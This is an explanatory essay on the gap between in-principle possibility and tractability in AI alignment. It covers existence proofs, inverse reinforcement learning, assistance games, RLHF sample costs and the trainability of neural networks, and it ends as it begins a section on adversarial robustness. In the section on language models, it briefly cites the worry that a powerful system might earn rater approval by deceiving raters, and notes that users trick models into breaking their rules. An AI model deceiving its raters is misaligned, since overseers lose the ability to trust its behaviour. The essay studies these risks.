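# In-Principle Possibility and Tractability in AI Alignment Arguments

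## What a possibility argument shows and what it leaves open

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to act as people intend, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Much of the argument about it concerns what is possible. Researchers have argued that a machine could learn human values by watching people, that a neural network could contain a safe rule of conduct, and that engineers could extract information a model has learned that does not appear in its outputs. Each of these is an existence claim, a claim that some object, method or outcome exists or could exist. It is a separate and often much harder question whether the thing is tractable, meaning that people can achieve it with the computation, data, time and staff they will actually have.

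Researchers make possibility arguments because a proof that alignment is impossible would make their field pointless, so ruling out such a proof is useful in itself. A possible solution also gives them a target. Some researchers first solve a problem assuming unlimited computing power, to learn what a solution would look like before they consider how much computing power it would need.

### An existence proof for aligned superintelligence

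A post on an online alignment forum contains a very pure example of a possibility argument. Its author was answering people who doubt that an aligned superintelligence, an AI that is far more capable than any human but still does what humans want, could exist even in principle. The proof is nonconstructive, meaning that it shows such an AI could exist but does not produce one.

The possibility argument starts from physics, which seems to allow only a finite amount of computation in the universe. A team of human advisers could then face only finitely many situations and give only finitely many answers. The team's conduct amounts to a rule that pairs each possible input with an output. A lookup table, which lists the output for every input, can hold any finite rule of that kind, and a circuit of simple logic gates can reproduce any lookup table. So for any good outcome the team could bring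 about, some possible circuit would do what the team would have done and reach the same outcome, even if nobody knows which circuit it is.

One reader objected that the proof yields a good circuit, which need not be a superintelligence. The author replied that any process achieving the best possible outcome deserves to be called one, and the critic parodied this as winning by definition. Another reader noted that a real machine, unlike a table in the mathematical sense, gives off heat and takes time to answer, so it affects the world through more than its outputs.

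In the most relevant exchange, a reader proposed a specific procedure. A system would model people and the world very accurately and predict how desirable a representative sample of people would find each possible state of the world, discounting the opinions of people who are drunk or ill and adjusting for those who would later change their minds. It would then average the results, subtract a penalty for uncertainty, pick the highest-scoring reachable state, and plan a route to it. The reply was that the danger lies in the search for the highest score. A parent can safely choose the best of 20 local childminders by dividing quality by cost, but a search over every possible arrangement of matter in eight cubic metres covers so many candidates that some will score well only through a mistake in the scoring.

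The recipe's author answered that the uncertainty penalty should grow with the size of the search. Picking one of 20 options takes a little over 4 bits of selection, while picking one arrangement of matter takes a large multiple of Avogadro's number (about 6 × 10^23) of bits. The amount of selection is the right quantity to worry about. But the penalty works only if the system's estimates of its own errors stay accurate under a search of that size, and nobody in the exchange worked out what it would take to get such estimates.

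*Turing Test Passing AI Implies Aligned AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a similar argument by replacement. It assumes that every human has a machine copy whose outputs no detector using up to 10^35 computing operations could distinguish from the original's. In the argument, these copies replace the people who run the world one at a time, starting with, say, the president of the United States. If a replacement detectably changed how the world turned out, the rest of the world would be a detector, which contradicts the assumption. So machines could replace everyone without changing the outcomes, which meets the post's first definition of aligned, "the same outcomes as human government".

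The chain has a gap even on its own terms, because each swap might shift the odds by an amount too small to detect, and these shifts can add up. The total shift over ten billion swaps is sure to stay within 1% only if each copy matches its original to about one part in a trillion. The post's author claims only that accurate copies exist, and leaves building and checking them to some more practical approach.

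When a problem is stated without limits on the resources a solution can use, it often invites answers that work in principle. *The Hard Core of Alignment Is Robustifying RL* defines alignment as building any given person's preferences into a smarter machine. It observes that scanning and uploading the person's mind would satisfy this definition, but calls that solution "spurious".

### Four claims that need separate evidence

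Suppose a safety team wants an interpreter for a neural network: a program that turns the network's internal workings into a description people can follow. Call it faithful if the description is correct. Someone who says that the team "could" have one might mean any of these:

- A faithful interpreter for the network exists.
- The data the team could collect would single it out from its rivals.
- The team could find it with an effort it can afford.
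- Running it would be cheap enough that developers would use it rather than go without.

Evidence for one of these is often not evidence for the next. A true hypothesis can exist even when the data cannot identify it. The standard example is the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds, which *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) retells with a date of 2030. One hypothesis is that all emeralds are green. Its rival is that they are green until 1 January 2030 and blue from then on. Every emerald inspected before that date fits both hypotheses, so inspecting more of them before then cannot show which is true. This is a failure of identifiability, the property that unlimited data of a given kind would settle which hypothesis is true.

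Even when people know that a solution exists, they can fail to find it, sometimes for decades. Graph theorists studying matchings (ways of pairing up the points of a network along its links) had an exact description of which networks allow a perfect pairing. But as Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026) recount in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, they could compute a pairing only by brute force until Jack Edmonds published an efficient algorithm in 1965. The gap between knowing that a solution exists and finding it does sometimes close, but in this case closing it took a new idea that did not come from the existence theory.

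The lookup table is impractical because it requires too many resources. Aaronson uses the same device to ask whether a computer could ever pass for a human in conversation. If a conversation is limited to 10^20 bits, which is generous, a finite table could list every possible conversation so far and the reply a person would give next. A program that passes the test therefore exists, but its table would not fit inside the observed universe. The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested a different possibility to Aaronson, in which a passing program exists that takes few resources to run, but finding it takes exponential resources. Neither program would be useful to an engineer, since the first is impossible to store and the second is impossible to find.

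An alignment approach must also be practical enough to compete with the alternatives. *Turing Test Passing AI Implies Aligned AI* raises the objection that avoiding powerful opaque systems may carry a "high alignment penalty", and that nobody has a way to make developers accept it. The post leaves enforcement to later work.

### Why "for every model" does not give a method

Logic makes part of the gap exact. Write M for a model, I for an interpreter, and F(M, I) for "I is faithful to M". The possibility argument gives

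∀M ∃I F(M, I)

or, in words, for every model there is some faithful interpreter. The safety team needs a procedure P, a single finite program, that takes any model and returns its interpreter:

∃P ∀M F(M, P(M))

It also requires P to finish within a budget, a condition that neither line includes. In the first line, each model may have a different interpreter, with nothing connecting them. A mathematician can still define a function that maps each model to one of its interpreters, but this function is only an infinite list of pairs, and there may be no program that generates it.

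Ladha and colleagues discuss a setting where correct circuits provably exist but no program can find them all. A circuit handles inputs of one fixed length, so solving a problem at every length takes an infinite family of circuits. Suppose we number all computer programs and require the circuit for length n to output whether program n ever halts. The correct circuit either always outputs yes or always outputs no, so a trivially small correct circuit exists for every n. But Alan Turing proved that no program decides halting in general, so no program can take any n and return the right circuit. Ladha and colleagues also give a condition that rules this out, which is that one fixed polynomial-time algorithm must generate all the circuits. A family that meets this condition can solve only problems that an ordinary efficient program could solve.

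### Three kinds of cost

A method's running time is the number of steps it takes once someone has the method. Tractability depends on how this number grows with the size of the problem, n. Multiplying two n-digit numbers the way schoolchildren do takes about n² steps. This is polynomial growth, meaning that the number of steps grows as a fixed power of n. Trying every setting of n on-off switches takes 2^n steps, which is exponential growth, since each added switch doubles the number of steps.

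Sample cost is the number of examples, labels or human judgements a method needs. A theorem of Leslie Valiant, which Aaronson presents, gives a figure for a simple kind of learning. A learner has a finite set H of hypotheses, one of them true, and sees labelled examples drawn at random. It wants a hypothesis with an error rate of at most ε, and will accept a probability δ of being misled. Then

m = (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ)

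examples are enough, where |H| is the number of hypotheses: any hypothesis that fits all m examples will do. With 2^50 hypotheses, a 1% error rate and a 1% chance of failure, m comes to about 3,930. The table sets these growth rates side by side, with times for a machine that does a billion steps a second.

| n | n² steps | 2^n steps | Examples needed to choose among 2^n hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
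| 10 | 100 (0.1 microseconds) | 1,024 (1 microsecond) | about 1,150 |
| 50 | 2,500 (2.5 microseconds) | 1.1 × 10^15 (13 days) | about 3,930 |
| 100 | 10,000 (10 microseconds) | 1.3 × 10^30 (40 trillion years) | about 7,390 |

As Aaronson stresses, the theorem does not help with the search for the right object among the candidates. A learner with 3,930 examples still has to find a hypothesis that fits them, and trying all 2^50 hypotheses at a billion a second can take up to 13 days. Going to 2^100 hypotheses less than doubles the number of examples needed but makes the search infeasible. Applying the hypothesis, once found, may take only a microsecond. Faster hardware helps less than one might hope. In an example from *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021), a machine doing 10^18 operations a second still needs 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, to check 10^27 combinations.

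A more efficient search than trying everything may exist, but for some learning problems there is reason to doubt it. Aaronson cites work by Michael Kearns and Valiant on inferring the rules of certain formal languages from examples of correct and incorrect sentences. Any polynomial-time method of finding a consistent hypothesis for that problem would also break the widely used RSA cryptosystem. The sample figure holds only if future cases come from the same distribution as the examples, which Aaronson considers the theory's most serious drawback. It therefore gives no guarantee for a system that meets new kinds of situations after training.

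### Worst cases, average cases and the classes P, NP and PSPACE

A worst-case guarantee covers every input of a given size, while an average-case guarantee covers typical inputs drawn from a stated distribution. An algorithm's worst-case and typical running times can differ greatly. The simplex method, a standard way to find the best plan under linear constraints, takes a number of steps exponential in the input size on its worst inputs, yet industry has used it for decades because such inputs rarely arise in practice. The later ellipsoid method is guaranteed to run in polynomial time on every input, but Ladha and colleagues report that its running time was too large for practical use.

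Cryptographers need hardness on average, since a code that is hard to break only for a few unusual keys leaves most users unprotected. In alignment, the kind of guarantee needed depends on how the inputs are chosen. Average-case performance may be good enough if they arrive more or less at random, but an attacker or a powerful search, like the one over arrangements of matter, will find the rare failures.

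Computer scientists sort problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them. P contains the problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. For example, a completed Sudoku grid is quick to check, even though filling one in may take a long search. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. It includes many questions about two-player games of bounded length, such as whether the first player can win whatever the opponent does. A claim that the first player can win is hard to check because the checker must account for every possible reply at every turn.

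P is contained in NP, which is contained in PSPACE. Most theorists expect the three to differ, but whether P equals NP remains open, so researchers usually state hardness results conditionally, as "no polynomial-time method exists unless P equals NP." Treating polynomial-time algorithms as practical is also a rule of thumb. Aaronson's counterexample is an algorithm that takes 1.00000001^n steps, which is exponential but in practice would be far faster than one that takes n^10000.

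### What "solvable in principle" means

Forum participants have argued at length over this phrase. One asked researchers to define each word when they use it. He or she complained that they usually make the claim in a single sentence and support it with a loose analogy, such as that humans manage to align with other humans, that language models mostly do what people want, or that engineers have solved other problems that looked impossible.

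One respondent took "in principle" to mean that some logically possible world contains a solution. The respondent accepted that, on this reading, alignment would be solvable in principle even if people would have solved it only had Abraham Lincoln survived 1865, and nobody alive could solve it. The questioner wanted to know whether people can reach a solution from the world as it now is, and proposed that "alignment" must at least mean controlling a system's components, as they change over time, so that with some high, guaranteed probability their effects do not cause human extinction. The claim that alignment is solvable is very likely true on the logical reading, but it then gives a research team almost no information about its prospects. The questioner's reading would make the claim much more informative, but the analogies fall far short of supporting it. Optimists about reaching a solution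 also keep the distinction. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike says, "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved."

People also disagree about how many systems a solution has to cover. One participant thought that almost nobody believes in a process that could take the design of any superintelligence and return an aligned version, and that nobody needs one, because a single aligned system would be enough and its builders could choose its design with alignment in mind. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) can therefore argue both that no procedure decides whether an arbitrary model is aligned and that a set of provably aligned AIs exists. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) uses "not solvable" in another sense, to mean that no one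 can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended deployment. Großmann grants that developers can meet narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, and that the worst-case hardness results he cites do not make every restricted system hard to verify. Someone who believes that one carefully built system could be safe can accept all of this. The remaining disagreement is over whether a system narrow enough to verify would be useful enough for anyone to build.

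## Learning human values from behaviour

People's behaviour reveals a good deal about what they want. Someone who makes coffee every morning presumably wants coffee, and a machine that observed this often enough could infer the preference without anyone writing it down. Alignment researchers have hoped to learn human values in general this way. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) repeats a principle from that work: "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour." The existence claim is that a large enough record of behaviour contains people's values, so a capable enough learner could extract them.

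### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions that earn a high total numerical reward. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set the problem in a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The learner sees a policy, assumes it is optimal, and has to recover the reward.

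Many rewards will fit. Label the actions so that the observed policy takes action 1 in every state. That policy is optimal exactly when

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

where R lists the reward in each state, P₁ and Pₐ hold the transition probabilities under the two actions, I is the identity matrix, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The term (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the total reward a person can expect from each state by keeping to the policy. The inequality requires action 1 to lead, on average, to states at least as good as those that action a leads to. R = 0 satisfies it, and so does any constant reward, because if every state pays the same then no action is better than any other. As Mario Martin notes in a university lecture, R and 5R also explain the same behaviour.

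The multiples are harmless, since R and 5R rank all outcomes in the same order. Researchers exclude the constant reward by adding a criterion, such as choosing the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. Watching the same person act optimally in many different environments narrows the candidates further. But these methods all assume that the person acts optimally, except perhaps for random mistakes.

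### Three readings of the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward and p is a planner, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. The pair fits an observed policy π if p(R) = π. They also assume the learner knows π completely, so more observation cannot help.

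Any reward then fits any policy. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that ignores its input and always returns π. Suppose someone always picks tea over coffee. At least three readings predict this perfectly:

| Planner | Reward | What the person is like |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for tea, 0 for coffee | Wants tea and gets it |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for tea, 0 for coffee | Dislikes tea and always chooses badly |
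| Returns "tea" whatever the reward | 0 for both | Wants nothing |

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. Take any pair (p, R) that fits. A program that outputs the pair needs only a few more characters to apply p to R and output π, so K(π) is at most K(p, R) plus a small constant. A short program can also build each of the three readings from π, so each reading is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward also takes only a few characters. So even if a learner found the true pair, a pair with exactly the opposite values would be about as simple.

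The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could devise one in which the true pair has the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the three readings above. They point to how detailed human biases are (an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine) and to disagreement between and within cultures about what counts as rational. The mirror-image result does not depend on this conjecture. They also sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help.

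The potential harm is large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, for any policy a system follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss. This is a worst case over all reward functions, including ones that no human has.

People judge each other's wants all the time, though, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. They call these beliefs "normative assumptions", and observation alone cannot supply them. In their example, Alice holds a very strong poker hand and calls a confident opponent, Bob. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that he is probably bluffing. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and take his confidence to mean that he has the better hand. A learner that could inspect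 her reasoning might tell these cases apart even though the call is the same, provided it knew what the parts of that reasoning stood for.

### Unlimited data and computing power

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion from the practical side. He posed the "easy goal inference problem", in which a learner must find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants. The learner has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano thought this problem was wide open.

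Christiano's reason was that a system meant to do better than people has to know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes. Predictive accuracy, the usual standard in machine learning, does not help, because a perfectly accurate model of a person only imitates that person. The model of error is therefore "the main affair". Existing models treat errors as random noise, but people err systematically, and Christiano doubted that describing those errors would be any easier than describing all of human behaviour. A principled attempt to work out what the brain optimises might well give the answer "reproductive success". He granted that the approach works in narrow domains where people are nearly rational, such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city.

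The original claim therefore failed on identifiability, regardless of whether the learning would be tractable. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the further possibility that people have no true utility function to recover, if some values are incommensurable, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held. A system that represents uncertainty about a person's utility function can still assume that one exists.

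### The cost of helping with an unknown goal

Tractability becomes the main question once researchers supply the missing assumptions about how people choose. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the problem as a game between a human and a robot. Both are rewarded according to the human's goal, but only the human knows which of a set Θ of possible goals that is. Each sees what the other does, so the robot gains by learning the goal and the human gains by teaching it. Later papers call these assistance games.

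Finding the best pair of strategies is a case of a more general problem in which cooperating players each hold private information. The general problem is NEXP-complete, so it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. NEXP is like NP, except that checking a solution may take exponential time. In an assistance game, however, the goal is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to reduce the game to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem with a single planner who cannot see the whole situation. The robot then needs to track only the current state and the probability it assigns to each goal.

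The reduced problem can still be very hard, because planning of this kind is PSPACE-complete even over a bounded number of steps. At each turn, the single planner must also choose a robot action and a rule that assigns a human action to each possible goal. With A human actions, B robot actions and |Θ| possible goals, there are A^|Θ| × B choices per turn.

In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed the exponential factor. The human knows the goal, and the robot's response to each human move is available during planning, so the algorithm can compute the human's best move for each goal directly instead of trying every rule that assigns moves to goals. The result is still optimal. They tested the method on a cooking game in which the robot does not know the recipe. With two ingredients, each player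 can add either one or wait, so the earlier approach has to consider 81 joint choices for three recipes and 2,187 for six, while the new method considers only the robot's three actions.

| Possible recipes | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | ran out of memory (16 GB) | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | ran out of memory (16 GB) | 0.31 seconds |

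*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) still describes planning in general assistance games as intractable at run time, even after the exponential saving in computation. It identifies a special class of games that a robot can solve exactly, because a single human move reveals the goal. In its example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, shape X requires a block at the side, while shape Y allows a block at the side or on top. A robot that assumes the person is acting as if alone treats a side block as only weak evidence for X. If it began with a probability of 1/4 for X, it raises this to 0.4 and completes Y, and no move by the person can prevent this. A robot that expects to be taught infers that a side block means X, because a person who wanted Y would have placed the block on top to rule out X. The method requires each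 goal to have a move that distinguishes it from the others.

Another way to reduce the computation is to accept approximate solutions. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that helps a person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft. The assistant can't see the plan, and there are over 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. With a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, even the best version of the assistant built only about 7% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues suspected that the algorithm had trouble learning to predict the goal and act on the prediction at the same time, from a very noisy signal. They trained a network to predict the goal and the person's next actions, and used a search procedure to plan with those predictions. The resulting assistant built about 27% of the house and reduced the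 number of blocks the simulated human placed or removed from about 200 to 158. Real participants rated it 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one.

The worst-case results were therefore a poor guide to this task. Houses have a regular structure that a network can learn, so the number of possible goals overstated the difficulty. But the experiment does not address the identifiability problem, because the researchers gave each participant a blueprint and so knew the true goal. The assistant also needed a good model of how people play. Models that assumed near-optimal play predicted real players' actions badly, and the best assistants came from a model that combined planning with imitation of recorded human games. Human behaviour had also mattered in Malik and colleagues' cooking game, where human-robot pairs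 made the right dish over 90% of the time when the simulated human taught as the theory expects, about 70% when a rational human ignored the robot, and about 40% when that human also made errors.

### How many judgements preference learning needs

Developers of language models mostly learn people's preferences by asking them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers, and developers train the model towards the kind people prefer. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers an answer with reward r to one with reward r′ with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(r − r′))). This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann meant, since it stipulates how choices relate to values.

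The number of comparisons needed depends on which answers people compare. Suppose a weak answer has reward 0, a good one 10 and a better one 11. The good answer loses to the weak one about once in 22,000 comparisons, and the better answer about once in 60,000. A developer who tests each against the weak answer needs tens of thousands of labels to see any difference. Tested directly against the good answer, the better one wins 73% of the time, which shows up within a few dozen labels. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in all earlier guarantees for collecting comparisons during training, the number required grew exponentially with the range of rewards. Other researchers had conjectured that this was unavoidable. The paper refutes the conjecture, at least where the Bradley–Terry model holds, with an algorithm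 that regularly replaces the answers it compares against with better ones, so that the number of comparisons it needs grows only polynomially.

Choosing pairs well also reduces the number of comparisons needed to rank answers. Twenty answers make 190 pairs, and drawing pairs at random takes about 1,100 comparisons on average to cover them all. Sorting the answers takes fewer than 100. But as *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out, sorting requires an immediate reply to each question and reliable, consistent preferences, while companies usually collect labels in batches from people who sometimes contradict themselves.

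According to *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), the number of preference labels needed depends on the comparisons' margin (how far apart the compared answers are) and connectivity (how well the comparisons link all the answers together). This draws on *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) by Pukdee and colleagues, whose bound on ranking errors contains a term proportional to 1/(k²λ), where k is the margin and λ measures connectivity. If the rest of that term shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, as such terms usually do, offsetting a halved margin takes 16 times as many labels. If two groups of answers are never compared, even indirectly, ranking one group against the other requires further assumptions, however many labels there are.

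To get within ε of the best policy, ordinary reinforcement learning can need a number of samples that grows as 1/ε². *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) cites recent results that reduce this to 1/ε when training penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, as RLHF usually does. At ε = 0.01, that means 100 times fewer samples, ignoring constants. The target is also easier, because the best policy under such a penalty stays close to the original model.

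Rare situations are expensive. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, considers two possible reward functions that differ only in a fraction α of situations, where labels lean towards one answer or the other by a small amount ε. Elsewhere the labels are coin flips. If acting on the wrong reward function costs γ, then after n randomly drawn situations a learner can still expect to lose at least

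(γ/4) exp(−nακ), with κ = 4ε artanh(2ε)

under one of the two. With α at 1% and labels that split 55 to 45, getting the loss down to a tenth of γ takes at least about 4,600 situations. About 46,000 are enough if the learner can recognise the rare ones, and people then need to label only about 460 of them. The paper's subtitle is "Why the Gap Always Wins", but this bound falls exponentially as n grows. A harder case is one where people make the same error whichever reward function is true. The labels would then look identical under both, and no quantity of them would help.

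Disagreement between people also creates an identifiability problem. If half of a population prefers one answer, there may be two camps with firm opposite views, or everyone may be nearly indifferent, and one vote per person cannot distinguish these cases. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies richer questions, such as asking the same person twice or allowing people to abstain. The number of responses needed grows with the inverse square of the margin to be detected, but only logarithmically with the number of questions. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) warns that fitting one reward to everybody produces a model suited to a "mythical" average user, which may serve the actual users poorly. Theorists have also proved lower bounds on the resources that agents with many objectives need to reach agreement.

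### What language models learned from text

The missing normative assumptions may be easier to obtain than the theorem suggests, because people write them down. In books and on websites, people explain what someone wanted, which of their own choices they regret and who behaved foolishly. A language model trained to predict this text learns to reproduce such judgements. The theorem still holds, since writing is also behaviour and could in principle be interpreted perversely, but it takes developers almost no effort to decide to take people's judgements at face value.

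Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, undercut some of the earlier pessimism about alignment. He was responding to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned that alignment was very hard. Yudkowsky had illustrated the danger with a genie that is asked to move someone's mother farther from the centre of a burning building and does so by throwing her out of it. Barnett read MIRI as claiming both that it is hard to specify a function that rates outcomes as an ordinary person would, and that it is hard to make an AI pursue that function. GPT-4 usually did what users meant and gave sensible answers to moral questions. Developers could soon ask such a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as the function. Barnett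 concluded that the first problem was easier than MIRI had suggested, but said that the second remained unsolved.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to "predict what a human will thumbs-up or thumbs-down". In his view, the complexity of values matters because developers have to get all of it into the system's preferences, which is much harder than getting it into the system's predictions. A comment on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* makes a similar point about models trained on human feedback: a powerful enough system might earn approval by deceiving the raters instead of doing what they intended.

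Barnett answered that he had never accused MIRI of expecting AI to misunderstand people. His claim was about having a usable function outside the system being trained. He endorsed another commenter's summary that the instruction "call GPT and ask it what's good" is very short, so the complexity of values no longer makes the target so hard to hit. A critic objected that the instruction to "dial a random phone number" and ask whoever answers is just as short, yet nobody thinks it would solve part of alignment. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model could be part of the system and share its knowledge.

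Barnett has the stronger case on cost. Language models delivered a fair approximation to ordinary moral judgement years before superintelligence, as a by-product of training that companies were paying for anyway, and he quotes a MIRI researcher who admits they did not expect such language ability so early. But Barnett's standard was a function about as good as an average person's judgement. Meeting it does not answer Christiano's question of how a system could improve on human decisions. It also leaves open whether the function would stay reliable under a powerful search, which could find outcomes that the function wrongly scores highly. One participant, Vojta Kovarik, accepted that current models do care about people's preferences and said the issue was whether powerful ones would do so robustly. He said he would change his mind if users could not trick models into breaking their rules,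 even without extra filters on inputs or outputs.

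## Whether training can find a safe network that exists

When a cleverly worded request gets a language model to break its rules, the model's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine what a neural network computes) are set badly for that request. Other weights would presumably have kept the model to its rules. A network can usually represent the rule we want, and mathematicians proved a very general version of this in the late 1980s. It doesn't follow that training will produce a network that does.

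### The universal approximation theorem

A network with one hidden layer of N units computes

g(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_N σ(w_N·x + b_N)

where x is the input, σ is a fixed function called the activation, and training adjusts the a's, w's and b's. Take any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region, any error ε above zero, and any continuous activation that is not a polynomial. The theorem, which George Cybenko, Kurt Hornik and others developed from 1988 onwards, guarantees that some N and some weights bring g within ε of f everywhere in the region.

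One explanation is that a group of units can form a bump, a function that is close to zero except in one small patch of the region. Adding together enough bumps of the right heights approximates f. This construction resembles the lookup table in the existence proof for aligned superintelligence, and it also becomes too large. If it divides the range of each of d inputs into ten intervals, it needs about 10^d bumps. Much smaller networks can approximate many functions, but the theorem doesn't specify their size. It also doesn't specify how many training examples are needed or how to find the weights, and it guarantees nothing about inputs outside the region.

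### Learning a parity

Training can fail for reasons other than size. In the parity problem, a learner sees random strings of n bits, each labeled "odd" if an odd number of bits in a fixed set of k positions are 1, and "even" otherwise. The learner does not know which k positions count.

A very small network can represent the answer. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) gives a construction with k + 1 threshold units, or 11 for k = 10. Each unit outputs one of two values, depending on whether a weighted sum passes a threshold. The units switch at different counts of 1s among the relevant bits, from 0 to k, and weights of alternating sign flip the network's output each time a unit switches.

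A small number of examples is enough to determine the answer. With n = 100 and k = 10, there are about 1.7 × 10^13 possible sets of bits. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong candidates. After 54 examples, the chance that any wrong candidate survives is below 0.1%. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) notes that, in general, roughly k log n examples are needed.

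The search is hard because a learner that has identified nine of the ten bits, and has one wrong, predicts the labels no better than a coin flip. This defeats methods that learn only from noisy averages over the data, which theorists call statistical query methods. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, mostly works this way, because it repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the average error on a batch of examples. Barak and colleagues report that statistical query methods need on the order of n^k queries to learn a parity.

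Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, can find the bits that count without searching through sets of them. Each bit gets an unknown that is 1 if the bit counts and 0 if it doesn't. Each example is then a linear equation in n unknowns, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and solving the system takes about n³ steps. The table compares this with trying every set of ten bits, assuming a billion steps or sets per second. It uses enough examples to keep the chance of failure below 0.1%.

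| Bits | Method | Examples | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Try every set | 54 | 1.7 × 10^13 candidates (5 hours) |
| 100 | Gaussian elimination | 110 | 10^6 steps (1 millisecond) |
| 1,000 | Try every set | 88 | 2.6 × 10^23 candidates (8 million years) |
| 1,000 | Gaussian elimination | 1,010 | 10^9 steps (1 second) |

So the number of steps needed depends on both the problem and the algorithm, and a small change to the problem can increase or decrease it sharply. Elimination works by adding equations to each other, so errors from a few wrong labels soon spread through all of them. Researchers believe that learning parity from even slightly noisy labels takes a number of steps that grows as n to a power proportional to k, and cryptographers have built schemes on that belief. In December 2025, *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis*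 reported that no known algorithm did better.

Experiments with real networks fit the theory. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) trained a network that could represent every parity of its input bits, with the relevant bits chosen at random. At about 30 input bits, training no longer beat chance in a reasonable time. Barak and colleagues had more success with inputs of the same length when the parity depended on at most four bits. There are 27,405 ways to choose four bits from 30, compared with about a billion subsets of any size. Many kinds of network found the answer within 100,000 training steps, usually after a long period in which the weights were improving but the error hardly moved.

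Even a guarantee that training cannot get stuck may not help much. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies a network built as a tree of small components, which can represent parity, and proves that no bad local minimum of a certain kind blocks the way to the solution. From a half-learned state, there is always a path along which the error falls, but it starts out extremely flat. For parity on n bits, the error at first falls no faster than the distance moved raised to the power n/2, which is the 50th power for 100 bits.

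The lower bound does not cover every way of using gradients. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from gradients on individual examples, which carry information that noisy averages lose. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that statistical query bounds do not automatically apply to every form of stochastic gradient descent, which uses small random batches. There is also no reason to think that a safe rule of conduct resembles a parity. The parity example shows that, in general, training cannot necessarily find everything a network can represent, and this applies equally to dangerous goals.

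### Robustness to small malicious changes

Researchers have tested the inference for longer on robustness, a property closer to safety. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to fool a network, such as a photograph of a cat with faint noise added so that the network labels it a truck. A classifier is robust if no alteration within a stated limit changes its answer from right to wrong. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly under every allowed alteration.

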